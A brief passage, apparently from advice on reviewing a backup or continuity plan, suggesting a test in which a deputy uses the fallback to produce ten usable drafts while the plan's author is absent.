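The most revealing check takes an afternoon. On a day when the plan's author is away, the reviewer gives the plan to the deputy and asks the deputy to produce ten usable drafts with the fallback.
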